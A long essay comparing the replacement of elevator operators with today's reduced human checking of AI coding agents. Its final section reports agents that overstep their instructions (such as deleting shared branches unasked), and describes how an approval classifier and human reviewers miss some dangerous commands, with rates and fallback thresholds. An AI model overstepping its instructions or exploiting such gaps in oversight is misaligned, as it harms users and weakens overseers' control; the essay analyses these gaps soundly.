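Some older rules assumed a human operator. New York's 1911 building code limited elevators to 700 feet a minute, based on what operators could handle. The Empire State Building's architects wanted 1,200. Otis installed elevators that could exceed the limit, ran them at 700 when the building opened in 1931, and planned to speed up 54 of them once the city changed the rule. The argument for the higher speed was that automatic controls, rather than operators' reflexes, now stopped the cars at the floors, though the cars kept their operators for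 another thirty years.

The fifth edition of the code did not appear until 1955. Elevator World's *The A17.1 Centennial* attributes the delay to the pace of change after the war, including the arrival of modern operatorless elevators. So for about five years, passengers ran the elevators in some office towers under a code last fully revised in 1937.

Without an operator to supervise them, passengers sometimes packed into a car beyond its limit. ASME reports that the new 1955 edition of the code therefore required passenger elevators to handle a 25 per cent overload. A car rated for 2,400 pounds, or sixteen people weighing 150 pounds each, now had to handle 3,000 pounds, or twenty people. An operator could have turned away the extra four, but the committee assumed that without one they would get in.

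Operators did not always prevent overloading. In 1897, an elevator in Pittsburgh carrying eleven passengers and an operator dropped from the fifth floor to between the second and third before its safety device caught it. A newspaper called the car overloaded. Elevator World's *Elevator Entrapments in the United States* reports that the jolt bruised everyone aboard. A stronger machine has the same safety margin on every trip, however busy or careless the people in it are.

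By the late 1960s, other rules required any car that ran "at any time without a designated operator" to have an electric bell that passengers could ring and some means of two-way conversation. The words "at any time" presumably covered dual-control elevators, whose owners might otherwise have argued that the rush-hour attendant made a telephone unnecessary. In 1972 the committee confirmed that elevators rising no more than 65 feet, with landings close together, needed only the bell.

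Inspectors took over some of the job of watching for faults. The eCode360 ordinance requires passenger elevators to be inspected every three months and their safety devices to be tested every year. The New York City Administrative Code requires owners to report any accident that leaves someone needing a doctor, and if the machinery has failed, the elevator must stay out of use until the city has re-inspected it. An operator who rode in the car all day might have noticed a loose latch sooner than a quarterly inspector would, although the Bureau of Standards had found many cars with operators aboard and the interlocks switched off.

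### Stuck between floors

Operators did not prevent breakdowns. Gray found more than 80 newspaper reports of people trapped in elevators between 1880 and 1930. Most of those elevators had an operator, who usually could not restart the car. Of the 51 cases where Elevator World gives a duration, 30 lasted an hour or less. Newspapers probably ignored many short stoppages, so the typical wait may have been shorter than these cases suggest.

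The longest of these entrapments lasted 22 hours. In 1906 a housekeeper in Philadelphia was alone in a private house, preparing it for the family's return, when the elevator stalled and left her with no way to call for help. Passengers in public buildings were more likely to be rescued quickly, because many cars and shafts had open metalwork and people outside could hear them shout. When a Georgia congressman and his friend tried to run an elevator after the operator had gone home, it stuck at the top of the shaft, and attendants heard their cries after about half an hour. Modern cars are solid and muffle shouting, so the telephone is more important.

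An operator could also persuade people not to climb out. Under the A17 code, door restrictors now keep passengers in by stopping them from opening the doors more than four inches unless the car is near a landing. *Summary of NIST/GSA Cooperative Research on the Use of Elevators* (Peacock, 2009) includes an estimate that, with floors ten feet apart, a restrictor that releases within 18 inches of a landing would lock people in for 70 per cent of the journey. One that releases only within three inches would do so for 95 per cent.

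Restrictors prevent falls into the shaft by holding a stalled car's doors shut, but they can also prevent escape. About half of the World Trade Center's elevators had them by September 2001, and the few known escapes from stalled cars on 11 September were from cars without them. A restrictor holds the doors shut whatever the reason for the stall, whereas an operator might have told passengers to stay in the car after an ordinary power cut and to get out on 11 September.

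### Strangers in the car

Operators had watched who got in. In 1963, some young women in New York avoided empty cars and waited until perhaps half a dozen people had boarded, according to the news item on Real Time 1960s. Some newer buildings had television cameras in the cars and screens in the lobby. The doorman at 166 East 61st Street said he had spotted a man he did not recognize, gone after him and thrown him out.

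This was a cheaper version of Shirley's plan for operators at a television console, since the doorman was already in the lobby. But it worked only in buildings that paid for a doorman, and only while he was looking at the screen. Even then, he could not reach an attacker until the car stopped.

Police had no figures showing that crime had risen since automatic elevators became popular. It may not have risen, or perhaps nobody had counted crimes in elevators separately. The rules on reporting accidents would not have produced that count, because a robbery is not an elevator accident.

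In 1972 the architect Oscar Newman used housing-police records to argue that tall public housing buildings in New York had more crime than low ones, much of it in shared indoor spaces such as lobbies, stairs and elevators. He didn't compare attended elevators with unattended ones, so his work can't show how many robberies an operator would have prevented. Still, nobody can leave or see into a moving elevator, so the women's caution in 1963 seems reasonable even without figures.

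### Automatic cars and burning floors

Operators once had duties in a fire. In 1912, a National Fire Protection Association committee advised operators in tall fire-resistant buildings to take the car into the fire zone, pick people up, and let them out only a few floors below to walk the rest of the way (reprinted in Schulte, 2013, *Fire Protection History-Part 220*). Short trips save a great deal of time. If the fire is on the fifteenth floor, a round trip to the twelfth covers six floors instead of the 28 to the lobby and back.

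Some operators also rescued people from fires. Fire Engineering's *High-Rise Firefighting Lessons Learned* credits Joseph Zito and Gaspar Mortillalo with bringing about 150 women out of New York's burning Triangle shirtwaist factory in 1911. They made seven or eight trips past the fire in open cages, until the bodies of women who had jumped into the shaft disabled the cars.

An automatic elevator cannot tell that a floor is on fire. Engineers had some warning of this, since Peacock mentions a 1935 report that judged automatic elevators unsuitable for escape. Sumka, who worked for Westinghouse, explains how one can deliver people to the fire:

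- A passenger who doesn't know where the fire is presses the button for that floor.
- Somebody on the burning floor presses the call button, then perhaps gives up and takes the stairs.
- Heat melts or deforms the call button or its wiring, which registers a call.
- The car travels to its highest or lowest call before reversing, and that call happens to be on the burning floor.

Once the car arrives, smoke can break the light beam that stops the doors from closing on passengers. The doors then stay open, which could leave passengers exposed to the smoke.

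On 5 August 1970, shortly before six in the evening, fire broke out on the 33rd floor of One New York Plaza, a 50-storey tower that was about a year old. Two security guards, Richard Little and Salvador Martinez, died in an elevator. Great Big City's *August 5, 1970 in New York history* says that their car opened on the burning floor by mistake because of heat-sensitive call buttons. *Compartmentation vs. Sprinklers* (Fire Engineering, 1980) is less clear. It says that Little found the fire and ran down a floor to alert the other guards, then he and Martinez pulled their jackets over their heads and got into an elevator. The jackets suggest that they expected smoke, so they may have meant to ride to the fire.

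Another ride that evening is better evidence. Two employees took firefighters up to the 32nd floor, then pressed the button for the lobby. The car went to the fire floor instead, and a blast of heat and smoke hit them. They managed to close the door, and the car continued up to the 36th floor, where firefighters resuscitated them, according to Fire Engineering. The two employees were in effect operating the elevator, but while an operator with a lever could have gone straight down, they could only press a button and hope that the controller would answer it before any other call.

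Four months later, on 4 December, three people died in a fire at 919 Third Avenue, a 47-storey tower. Powers (1971) reported on the fire for the city's fire underwriters in *Office Building Fire, 919 Third Avenue, New York City*. A 1971 Fire Engineering headline about three deaths in a New York building's elevator almost certainly refers to the same fire.

The missing operators were only part of the problem. Towers of this period had sealed windows, large open floors and ventilation systems that spread smoke. The fires would have been serious even with an operator in every car. But a 1974 fire in São Paulo suggests that operators could still save lives. Of the 601 people in the Joelma Building's offices, 179 died, and about 300 of the 422 survivors escaped by elevator. Sumka gives part of the credit to the operators, who ran the cars express and stopped only where people needed them. The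 escapes also depended on luck, because the fire did not cut the power early on. Smoke and heat eventually stopped those elevators too.

### The firefighters' switch

The A17 committee responded by taking automatic elevators out of passenger use during a fire. It had published guidance in an appendix in 1969, a year before the New York fires, and added an expanded version to the code itself in 1973.

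The first stage, called recall, begins when someone turns a key in the lobby or a smoke detector goes off near the elevators or in their machine room. A detector far down the corridor does not trigger it. Every automatic car then cancels its calls and goes to the ground floor without stopping, or to another floor if the smoke is at ground level. The stop switch in the car no longer works, presumably so that a frightened passenger can't strand everyone. The cars park with their doors open, which lets firefighters see which ones have come back and search for any that have not.

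In the second stage, a firefighter uses a key to run the car from inside. From 1981 the code required this on every automatic elevator that had recall. The landing buttons remain disabled, and the doors open only while the firefighter holds a button. If they begin to open onto smoke, the firefighter lets go and they close again. So in a fire, the code puts a trained operator back in control of where the car goes and whether its doors open.

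The Hawaii Legislature's *Act 67* (1974) required buildings with more than five floors and an automatic elevator to have a key switch at street level for at least one elevator. The switch cancelled existing calls, blocked new ones and brought the car down without opening the doors at any other landing. The same key worked a switch inside the car. Elevators ordered from July 1974 onwards also had to meet the A17 code and its 1973 supplement.

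The act's description of the switch does not mention smoke detectors, so on an older elevator somebody might have to reach the lobby with a key to use it. That would probably have been too late for Little and Martinez, who got into their car within minutes of finding the fire. The switch could have saved the two employees from their detour to the fire floor, since firefighters were already in the building.

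Recall can also fail. *Fire Death in Elevator Laid to Human Error*, in the Los Angeles Times, covered a 1988 Los Angeles fire that killed someone in an elevator. It reported that three cars had stopped on the 11th and 13th floors with their "independent service" switches on, a setting that lets someone in the car run it and ignore landing calls. An Otis director said the safety system had worked perfectly in a test a few weeks earlier. But a maintenance worker said she had pressed a call button on the 19th floor after the fire started, and an elevator came promptly. If she was right, at least one car was still answering landing calls during the fire.

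### People who cannot take the stairs

Since 1973 the elevator industry has told people not to use an elevator in a fire. In *Fire Escape?*, Lorenz quotes an industry official who says some colleagues consider it their most successful message ever. The advice is little help to someone on the fortieth floor who uses a wheelchair and can't take the stairs. In 2004 a Maryland judge ruled that a shop had to consider disabled people in its emergency plans, after a mall evacuation left a disabled woman behind.

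The rule can also be wrong for people who can walk. On 11 September 2001, nearly 3,000 people got out of the World Trade Center's south tower because they used the elevators in the 16 minutes before the second plane hit it.

In 2009, American model codes began to include optional provisions for evacuating the public by elevator. Under a plan that Peacock reprints, the cars would not respond to the floor buttons and would run as shuttles. They would first clear the burning floor, the one above it and the two below, and then work down from the top of the building. This resembles the 1912 instructions to operators, though the cars would go all the way to the lobby, and the elevator lobbies on each floor would need protection from smoke. The Stratosphere Tower in Las Vegas has a simpler plan, in which people run the evacuation elevators manually in an emergency and the tower never admits more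 people than the elevators can carry out in an hour.

### Attendants in the subway

For decades, attendants rode in New York subway elevators that did not need an operator. The protests against reassigning them concerned five of the city's deepest stations, according to Elevator World. Riders there stood to lose a familiar adult in a closed car far below the street, and the stairs are a poor alternative at that depth for anyone who feels unsafe.

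Newer elevators can connect passengers with an emergency centre by voice, video or text. Text helps a deaf passenger, who could not have used the old telephone. But someone at the other end of a video link can't hold the door for a person on crutches or step between two passengers who are fighting.

### How long the replacements took

The first large office building with operatorless elevators dates from 1950. Measured from then, some substitutes for the operator arrived very late.

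| What an operator could do | Substitute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Call for help from a stalled car | Telephone or alarm | 1937, 13 years before |
| Turn people away from a full car | Capacity for a 25 per cent overload | 1955, 5 years after |
| Notice a stranger | Camera with a screen in the lobby | By 1963, up to 13 years after |
| Keep the car away from a fire | Recall to the ground floor | 1973, 23 years after |
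| Take rescuers up to a fire | Firefighters' control inside the car | 1981, 31 years after |
| Bring down people who can't use stairs | Evacuation elevators (optional) | 2009, 59 years after |

The dates are those of the model code or the earliest report, and many buildings took longer. Engineers noticed some of these tasks before the operators had gone. They required telephones in advance, and by 1935 they had doubts about automatic elevators in fires.

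How often operators did a task seems to better explain when engineers automated it. Early on, engineers automated what operators did on every trip, such as stopping level and watching the doors, because an elevator that did these badly would have annoyed or injured people within a day. A building could go decades without a serious fire, and until one happened, its automatic elevators would have seemed to do everything the operators had done.

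How visible a harm was also affected whether it led to a rule. After the 1970 fires killed five people, New York passed a high-rise fire safety law. No accident reports recorded the women who waited for a fuller car in 1963, and landlords decided whether to install cameras for them.

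## How much of the public's acceptance was justified by reliability?

People could have come to accept operatorless elevators for reasons unrelated to safety. We can sort the causes of acceptance by asking whether each would have worked as well on an unsafe elevator. A recorded voice could have reassured passengers just as well in a car with faulty door locks, but a strict inspector would have closed that car instead of approving it.

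The test can be written as a ratio:

R = P(acceptance | safe elevator) ÷ P(acceptance | unsafe elevator)

P(A | B) means the probability of A given B, and acceptance means that people ride without an operator and without objecting. If R is 1, people would have accepted an unsafe elevator as readily as a safe one, so their acceptance is no evidence that the elevator was safe. The higher R is, the stronger the evidence that it was safe.

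Statisticians call R a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds one held before seeing the evidence by R gives the odds one should hold afterwards. Suppose half the elevators in a city are unsafe, and a strict inspector leaves open 95 per cent of the safe ones and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones. R for the inspector's approval is 9.5, so an open elevator is about 90 per cent likely to be safe. If a lax inspector leaves open the same share of safe elevators but 85 per cent of the unsafe ones, R is only 1.1, and an open elevator is about 53 per cent likely to be safe.

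### Ten thousand uneventful rides

Repeated riding is probably the commonest reason people stop worrying about elevators, but it is very weak evidence about fatal risks. If each ride carries a fatal risk p, the chance of surviving n rides is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 rides:

| Fatal risk per ride | Chance of 10,000 uneventful rides |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.905 |

The second elevator is a hundred times as dangerous, yet R is only 0.999 ÷ 0.905, or about 1.10. After four years at ten rides a day, 250 days a year, a rider who started out thinking the two risks equally likely should be 52.5 per cent confident of having the safer elevator. Raising R to 10 would take about 233,000 rides, or 93 years at the same rate.

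A survey of living riders would be even less informative because it would leave out anyone killed by an elevator, so every elevator would appear to have caused no deaths.

Riders do learn about things that happen often. American elevator accidents now send roughly a thousand people to emergency rooms for every passenger they kill. If that ratio held for both imaginary elevators, then over 10,000 rides the safer one would injure its rider about once and the other about a hundred times, so riders could tell them apart without statistics.

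But injuries and deaths often have different causes. In Massachusetts figures for 1913 to 1917 that Oakes and Dickinson reprinted, falling down the shaft or being caught between the car and the shaft accounted for 72 per cent of deaths in industrial elevator accidents but only 37 per cent of injuries. An elevator that causes few minor injuries can therefore still have a fatal hazard, such as a landing door that opens when the car isn't there.

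### Ten causes of acceptance

In the table below, "unsafe" means much more likely to kill someone on an ordinary day, for example because the landing doors don't lock. Apart from the figure for repeated riding, the ratios are judgements based on the history, not measurements.

| Cause of acceptance | Would it have worked on an unsafe elevator? | R |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocks and inspection | Not if an inspector found the fault and could close the elevator | High with enforcement, near 1 without |
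| Code approval | Only if the code had overlooked the hazard | Above 1 for known hazards, near 1 for new ones |
| Insurers' scrutiny | Less well, since the insurer would want repairs or a higher premium | Probably well above 1 |
| Telephone | Yes, it would comfort passengers just as much | Near 1 |
| Recorded voices | Yes, with the same tape | 1 |
| Advertising | Yes, with the same picture of a grandmother | Near 1 |
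| Operators kept for show | Yes, and perhaps better | 1 or below |
| Owners' savings | Yes, until accidents cost more than the wages saved | Above 1 for gross dangers, near 1 for rare ones |
| Lack of an alternative | Yes, the stairs would be just as long | Near 1 |
| Repeated riding | Yes, nearly every rider would have a clean record | 1.1 |

R measures only what acceptance reveals about safety, so a useful device can score badly. For example, a telephone gets help to a stalled passenger but doesn't indicate whether the door upstairs is locked. The ratio for keeping an operator could even be below 1, because an owner who had doubts about a car had an extra reason to keep an operator in it.

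Interlocks score well mainly because of the people who checked them, since nobody inside the car can test the locks on the other landings.

Checking was more useful in some places than in others. In one state, every elevator that Oakes and Dickinson's inspectors examined had the interlock the law required. In many parts of another state, people seemed unaware of the law. In New Jersey, 559 of the 1,466 landings they inspected lacked the type of interlock that state law required, though some of the older devices predated the law.

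Insurers sometimes got owners to install interlocks where the law had not. Oakes and Dickinson reported that in many cases owners had installed them after a notice from an insurance inspector. Insurers have good reason to look for faults because they pay for the accidents, and they see claims from many buildings. But this evidence dates from 1918 and 1919. Figures for what insurers charged office towers with and without operators in the 1950s would be more useful, and none seem to have survived in print.

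The owner of a big building could also judge the risk much better than any passenger could. Suppose a tower's elevators carry 10,000 riders a day, 250 days a year. At a daily risk of death of 1 in 100,000 per rider, they would kill 25 people a year, and no saving on wages would have kept them running. At 1 in 10 million, they would kill one person every four years. So the fact that owners kept using operatorless elevators is decent evidence that the elevators weren't grossly dangerous.

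It is much weaker evidence against a danger that rarely caused an accident in any one building, such as the gap between the two doors, which killed children. Hardly any owner would have seen even one case.

### Calibrated trust, overtrust and disuse

Researchers who study automation have terms for mismatches of this kind. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished *misuse*, which is relying on automation too much, from *disuse*, which is neglecting automation that would help. They also described *abuse*, in which designers or managers automate a task without enough thought for how that will affect people's performance.

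Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. *Overtrust* exceeds the machine's abilities and can lead to misuse, while *distrust* falls short of them and can lead to disuse.

People have trusted elevators both too little and too much. Owners who paid operators to ride in cars that could safely run themselves were engaging in disuse, at least on quiet afternoons when there was no crowd to manage. During the 1970 fire at One New York Plaza, two employees trusted a car to do something it couldn't reliably do. They pressed the lobby button, and the car took them to the burning floor instead.

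Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See call it poor *resolution* when a large difference in a machine's ability makes only a small difference to people's trust. A passenger who is equally relaxed in the elevators of a well-maintained downtown tower and a neglected loft building shows poor resolution. *Specificity* is trusting a machine for some purposes or at some times and not others. Notices telling people to use the stairs in a fire are meant to create specificity, so that people trust the elevator except during a fire.

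Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone with an office on the fortieth floor may ride the elevator every day and never trust it. The young women who waited for fuller cars in 1963 relied on elevators too, but warily. Passenger numbers therefore don't measure trust, and much of the public's apparent confidence may only reflect people's need to get to work.

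Several findings in Lee and See's review help explain why trust drifts away from safety:

- People who don't trust a machine tend not to use it, so they never see it work.
- False alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect. The machine hadn't changed, only what people had heard about it.
- A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. By the same logic, a car that jerked now and then might have worried passengers more than one with no landing locks at all, which would feel the same on every trip.

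Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, propose a causal test for justified trust that is close to the ratio. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The trust is *warranted* to the extent that it changes. If people trust an AI model because its screens look polished, making its predictions worse won't affect their trust, so that trust is unwarranted. Trust based on an elevator's recorded voice is similar. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this kind of test as the typical way to check whether people trust an AI tool appropriately, using reliance as a proxy for trust.

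It would be unethical to run that experiment on elevator passengers, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports running it on people taking advice from a chatbot. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. For the first four discussions, the researchers instructed some advisers to argue only for correct answers and others only for wrong ones.

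When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful advisers 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the researchers concluded that a good track record made no difference. So people could tell good advisers from bad ones only when they learned how the advice had turned out.

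Even feedback had only a limited effect on whether people followed advice. In one experiment, the last question was one that the participant had felt unsure about. On that question, 61 per cent of participants still adopted the answer of an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four, compared with 95 per cent for an adviser with a perfect record.

People can learn a lot from practice when they can see the results. In the experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants predicted from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. They steadily improved, even when the researchers had reversed the signal so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. Elevator passengers get good feedback of this kind about waiting times but almost none about landing locks, because an ordinary trip ends the same way whether or not the lock on the ninth floor works.

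### When is habit reasonable?

One objection is that this asks far too much of passengers, who can reasonably rely on inspectors, insurers and code committees to judge the evidence, as they do with bridges and medicines.

The arithmetic supports the objection. An unsafe elevator carries passengers only if it is open and people are willing to ride it, so the ratio has two parts:

R = [P(open | safe) ÷ P(open | unsafe)] × [P(ride | open and safe) ÷ P(ride | open and unsafe)]

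For passengers who ride any elevator that is open, the second bracket is 1. With the strict inspector from earlier, the first bracket is 9.5, so R is still 9.5. Habit doesn't help these passengers recognize which elevators to avoid, but it doesn't need to, because the inspector has already closed most of them.

Knowles and Richards (2021) make a similar argument about AI in *The Sanction of Authority*. Members of the public can't assess every system they encounter, and often don't know they have encountered one. Knowles and Richards argue that the public needs expert auditors with the power to enforce rules, and visible penalties when somebody breaks them. They even think that explaining to the public how AI works could erode trust, because it might imply that individuals are supposed to check the systems themselves.

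Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, put more weight on understanding. They argue that if nobody understands a perfectly safe system, people will either accept it blindly or reject it entirely, and they want schools to teach people when to trust AI. The history of elevators suggests that Knowles and Richards are closer to the truth about ordinary passengers. Very few riders can have known the difference between a contact and an interlock, and teaching them would have saved fewer lives than fixing the locks. Education helps more when the user has a decision to make, such as whether to take the elevator in a fire.

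The institutional defence works only where the institutions do their job, and people keep their habits when they visit other cities. In 1918, a Philadelphian used to a city that required interlocks on all passenger elevators would probably have been just as calm riding in uptown Manhattan, where few landings had them. That calm was a mistake in Manhattan but reasonable in Philadelphia, though less so in the buildings the city's inspector had overlooked.

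By the time operators left, the institutions knew a lot about landing doors. They had also had decades to notice if passenger-run elevators were disastrous. About 1,800 automatic elevators were running in the Bronx and Queens in 1936. If each carried 200 passengers a day, a fatal risk of 1 in 100,000 per trip would have killed about 1,300 people a year. Coroners could not have missed that many deaths, which would have been more than twenty times the yearly toll on all of Manhattan's elevators before 1919.

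At 1 in 10 million, the toll would have been 13 a year. If removing the operator had doubled the risk, it would have been 26. To notice the difference, someone would have had to keep careful, separate counts for elevators with and without operators and adjust for the number of trips. Nobody is known to have done this. New York therefore had good evidence that operatorless elevators were not a catastrophe, but little evidence on whether they were somewhat more dangerous than attended ones.

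### Safe elevators and the reasons people rode them

Passengers around 1960 were very probably right to ride without an operator on ordinary trips in well-maintained buildings. Interlocks and sensing doors protected them at the doorway, where most elevator deaths had occurred earlier in the century, and thousands of passenger-run elevators had been in service for decades. This conclusion deserves high confidence, though it rests more on the machinery and the absence of any visible disaster than on a proper count of accidents.

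It is much less certain that the same elevators were as safe without operators as with them. They were probably less safe in a fire until firefighters could recall them, and they remained less safe for longer for small children caught in the gap between the two doors. In those situations, people trusted elevators more than they should have.

Elevators without operators were safe, but most people rode them for weaker reasons than that. They needed to get upstairs, the operator was gone because the owner no longer wanted to pay one, and after a few weeks the buttons felt normal. Under Jacovi and Miller's definition, a person can have unwarranted trust in a trustworthy system, and the system will still work as they expect.

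The best evidence that safety was not what kept people riding elevators is that they also rode unsafe ones. When the Bureau of Standards checked interlocks in uptown New York, more than half the landings it checked were unprotected. The cars were still running, and Oakes and Dickinson didn't mention any passengers who had refused to get in.

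## How far have humans been removed from the work of AI agents?

A programmer in late 2026 can give an AI agent a task in the morning and let it run commands until the afternoon without approving any of them. People still do most of the planning, but they check fewer and fewer of the steps. Most of the available measurements come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells a programming agent, Claude Code. The company can see how people use its product, but it has a commercial interest in the results.

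### How a coding agent asks permission

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked its users for approval by default. A task went round this cycle:

1. The user describes the task, such as fixing a failing test.
2. The model picks an action, perhaps a command that deletes some old files.
3. The program around the model compares the action with a list of rules. Reading a file goes ahead at once, but a command that no rule covers has to wait.
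4. The user reads the command and approves it, refuses it, or tells the program not to ask about that kind of command again.
5. The program runs the approved command and returns the output to the model, which picks its next action.

Anthropic estimates that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to these prompts. At ten seconds each, answering 200 prompts takes about 33 minutes, and the developer has to stay near the screen all day.

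Telling the program not to ask again saves time, but it can permit much more than the user had in mind. A rule that allows any Python command looks narrow. But a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger, so the rule permits almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules like the Python one. (It isn't clear whether those are shares of all users or only of the people who had written rules.)

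A quarter of interactive sessions started in a "bypass" mode that skips the prompts. People in uptown New York similarly left working elevator interlocks switched off.

### Letting a second model decide

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Auto mode gives the user's job in step 4 to another AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works.

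The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check, since the user can review the edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

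The classifier first decides quickly whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. If the second decision is also to block, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, the program shuts the agent down.

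Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete those matching a pattern. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and a deletion on the server could be permanent.

| Mode | Who decides on a new shell command | When the user gets a say |
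|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user | Before the command runs |
| Auto mode | A second model | After repeated refusals, or when the agent chooses to ask |
| Bypass | Nobody | Only by watching and interrupting |

The second look makes auto mode less annoying but less safe. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the second look cut that to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the second look raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With only 52 cases, the true rate with the second look could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

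Anthropic said the 17 per cent was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been carefully reviewing every action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How long agents run alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, before auto mode, reports how long Claude Code worked in each turn. A turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

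Long unattended runs were therefore very rare. They are probably more common now, since Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step (in the loop), while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (on the loop).

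That is plausible, but the figures may compare different kinds of people. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have liked auto-approval from the start.

The interruptions are also weak evidence that people were watching for danger. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by reason. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most interruptions seem to have been about getting the work done.

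Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Claude classified 73 per cent as having some human involvement and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent). Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people tend to be less involved when there is more to check. Claude had no access to any review that happened later in customers' own systems, so the true figures for human involvement may be higher.

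People keep more control over what the agent sets out to do. In a separate Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, users made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plans.

### AI's share of the laboratories' work

Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. It also disclosed that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported both figures in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

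That report gives no counting method. If Claude writes 900 lines of routine tests and an engineer writes the 100 lines that control who can see customers' data, Claude has written 90 per cent of the code by length. The reported figure also doesn't show how much of Claude's code a person read before the company used it.

Reading all the code would be hard. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would be responsible for 4,500 at the new rate, and would have to read more than nine lines a minute for eight hours to review them all. Human review had already become the bottleneck by June, when Claude's share of the code was 80 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

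Anthropic also reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its model research and development in August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. Claude leads a task if it can do most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). About 90 per cent of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks under close human direction. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so they must overlap.

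Anthropic based the 26 per cent on ratings by its own models, according to its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. If those models tend to overrate or underrate Claude's part in a task, the estimate will be wrong in the same direction. The definition also leaves "supervision" vague, so a researcher who reads every result and one who glances at a summary on Friday could both count as supervising.

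OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures running time instead, and reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, a researcher who did nothing but watch could spend about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work. Running time isn't the same as useful output, and people still had to steer the agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

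Outsiders can check little of this. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) summarizes its findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help competitors.

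### Do reviewers catch dangerous commands?

Before changing the default, Anthropic tested how well people review commands. Through an outside vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as usual. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

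Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how often one caught what the other missed, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, so people clicking through prompts like this would have added almost nothing as a second check.

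Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop could reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands out of six.

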